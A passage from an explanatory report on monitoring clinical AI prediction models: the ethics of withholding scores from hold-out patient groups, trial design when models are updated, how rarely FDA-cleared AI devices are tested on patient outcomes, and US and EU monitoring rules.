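Their figures imply that about 2.2% to 2.4% of women would develop pre-eclampsia without the score, compared with about 2.0% with it. Withholding it from 10,271 women would lead to roughly 15 to 35 extra cases. That group would still be too small to show reliably that the score helps, because the standard error of its pre-eclampsia rate is about 0.15 percentage points and the benefit is only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The plan also withholds scores only shortly before each update. A hospital that wants to keep checking whether the score helps would need to withhold it from a larger group, and do so continuously.

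The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, using a withheld group costs less in large populations than never updating the model or retraining it on affected records. One assumption is that a more accurate estimate of what the risk would be without the score leads to better outcomes. This does not hold for the cancer centre's radiotherapy model, because its original forecasts were correct but using them still killed patients.

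### The ethics of withholding predictions

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes the risks of both using and omitting a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom no score is calculated. These patients may lose a benefit, usually without their consent, and their doctors have no score to discuss with them. But without the group, retraining can make scores less accurate in general and too low for some patients, especially those at high risk.

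Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may work badly for everyone else. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or districts at least gives everyone in the same place the same care, but it makes care unequal between places, and the places chosen may not be typical.

SPARRA, a Scottish score, forecasts each person's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year, and family doctors can use it to decide whom to follow up. Chislett and colleagues think a trial could justifiably withhold the score for some patients, because doing so is unlikely to cause immediate harm. But they argue that withholding the Epic Sepsis Model's warnings would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, because those patients are already in hospital and a missed warning could kill them.

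The objection to withholding a sepsis alert is strong when there is good evidence that the alert saves lives. There was no good evidence of this for the original Epic model, whose predictions before the first sign of treatment were no better than guessing. Withholding its alerts from a random half of patients in 2018 would have put few people at risk and could have exposed the problem years earlier.

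Doctors generally consider a randomised trial ethical when experts don't know which option is better. Chislett and colleagues accept that this can be true when a hospital first introduces a system. The best time to randomise is therefore at introduction, before anyone has shown that the system helps and before staff depend on it. Once a trial has shown a substantial benefit in an emergency setting, the case for withholding predictions is much weaker, and a hospital may have to rely on causal corrections for treatment instead.

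### Models that change during a trial

Balcarcel and colleagues warn that planning, running and publishing a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital that enrols 100 patients a month would need 22 months to reach 1,100 in each group.

If the developer updates the model twice during that time, the comparison remains fair as long as assignment is still random, but the result is the average effect of three versions. Each version would have only about 370 patients per group, with a standard error of about three percentage points, so the trial couldn't show which one was best. The average may still be the most useful figure for a hospital buying a system that the developer will keep updating.

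Comparing an update with the previous version can be cheaper than repeating the whole trial. The hospital could run both versions in the background and randomise only the patients on whom they disagree, since the others would get the same alert either way. This works if alerts for one patient don't take staff away from another. The comparison shows which version is better, but not whether either is better than having no alerts. For that, the hospital would still need results from an earlier trial or a group of patients whose alerts are withheld.

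### How often anyone runs a controlled check

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three of the 34 had a main outcome that directly matters to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. For 28, the main outcome was accuracy or another stand-in for such outcomes.

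The number of controlled comparisons must be smaller than 34, because most of the studies were observational and the paper's breakdown lists four as retrospective. However, the search for registered trials relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it could have missed trials without a link, including those that began after clearance. More than three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and many of them interpret images instead of forecasting events. The count is therefore better evidence that controlled checks are rare than of their exact number. An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, similarly found that six of 691 devices cleared by 2023 reported a randomised trial.

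Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives for the lack of trials of medical AI. Most AI devices reach the US market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, which may never have been tested in a trial itself. Investors reward clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device without evidence that it helps patients. A trial costs the manufacturer money and might show no benefit.

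### What regulators require

US manufacturers must report adverse events and follow quality rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), they can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, and then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans is not binding. If a plan requires only an accuracy check after each update, a retrained model like the one at the cancer centre could pass, because that model's accuracy improved after its use had caused deaths.

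The FDA has also drafted broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the draft recommends how manufacturers should describe their monitoring plans. An FDA agenda lists the final version as forthcoming. Congress gave the agency 90 days after its fiscal year 2026 funding passed to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after deployment. None of these measures creates a general duty to compare patients treated with and without a system.

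The EU AI Act goes further on monitoring. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life. Developers of systems that continue to learn in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into future inputs. This requirement addresses the runaway feedback loops found in predictive policing, but it doesn't clearly cover a fixed model whose forecasts cause harm by changing treatment. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024).

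These duties do not yet have much practical effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 15. Under the European Union's amending text, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 72 itself, but it does postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

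The amendment also dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Articles 15 and 72 don't require a controlled comparison, but the Commission could use that guidance to recommend withheld groups where they are safe and to ask providers how they will separate a system's own effects from drift.
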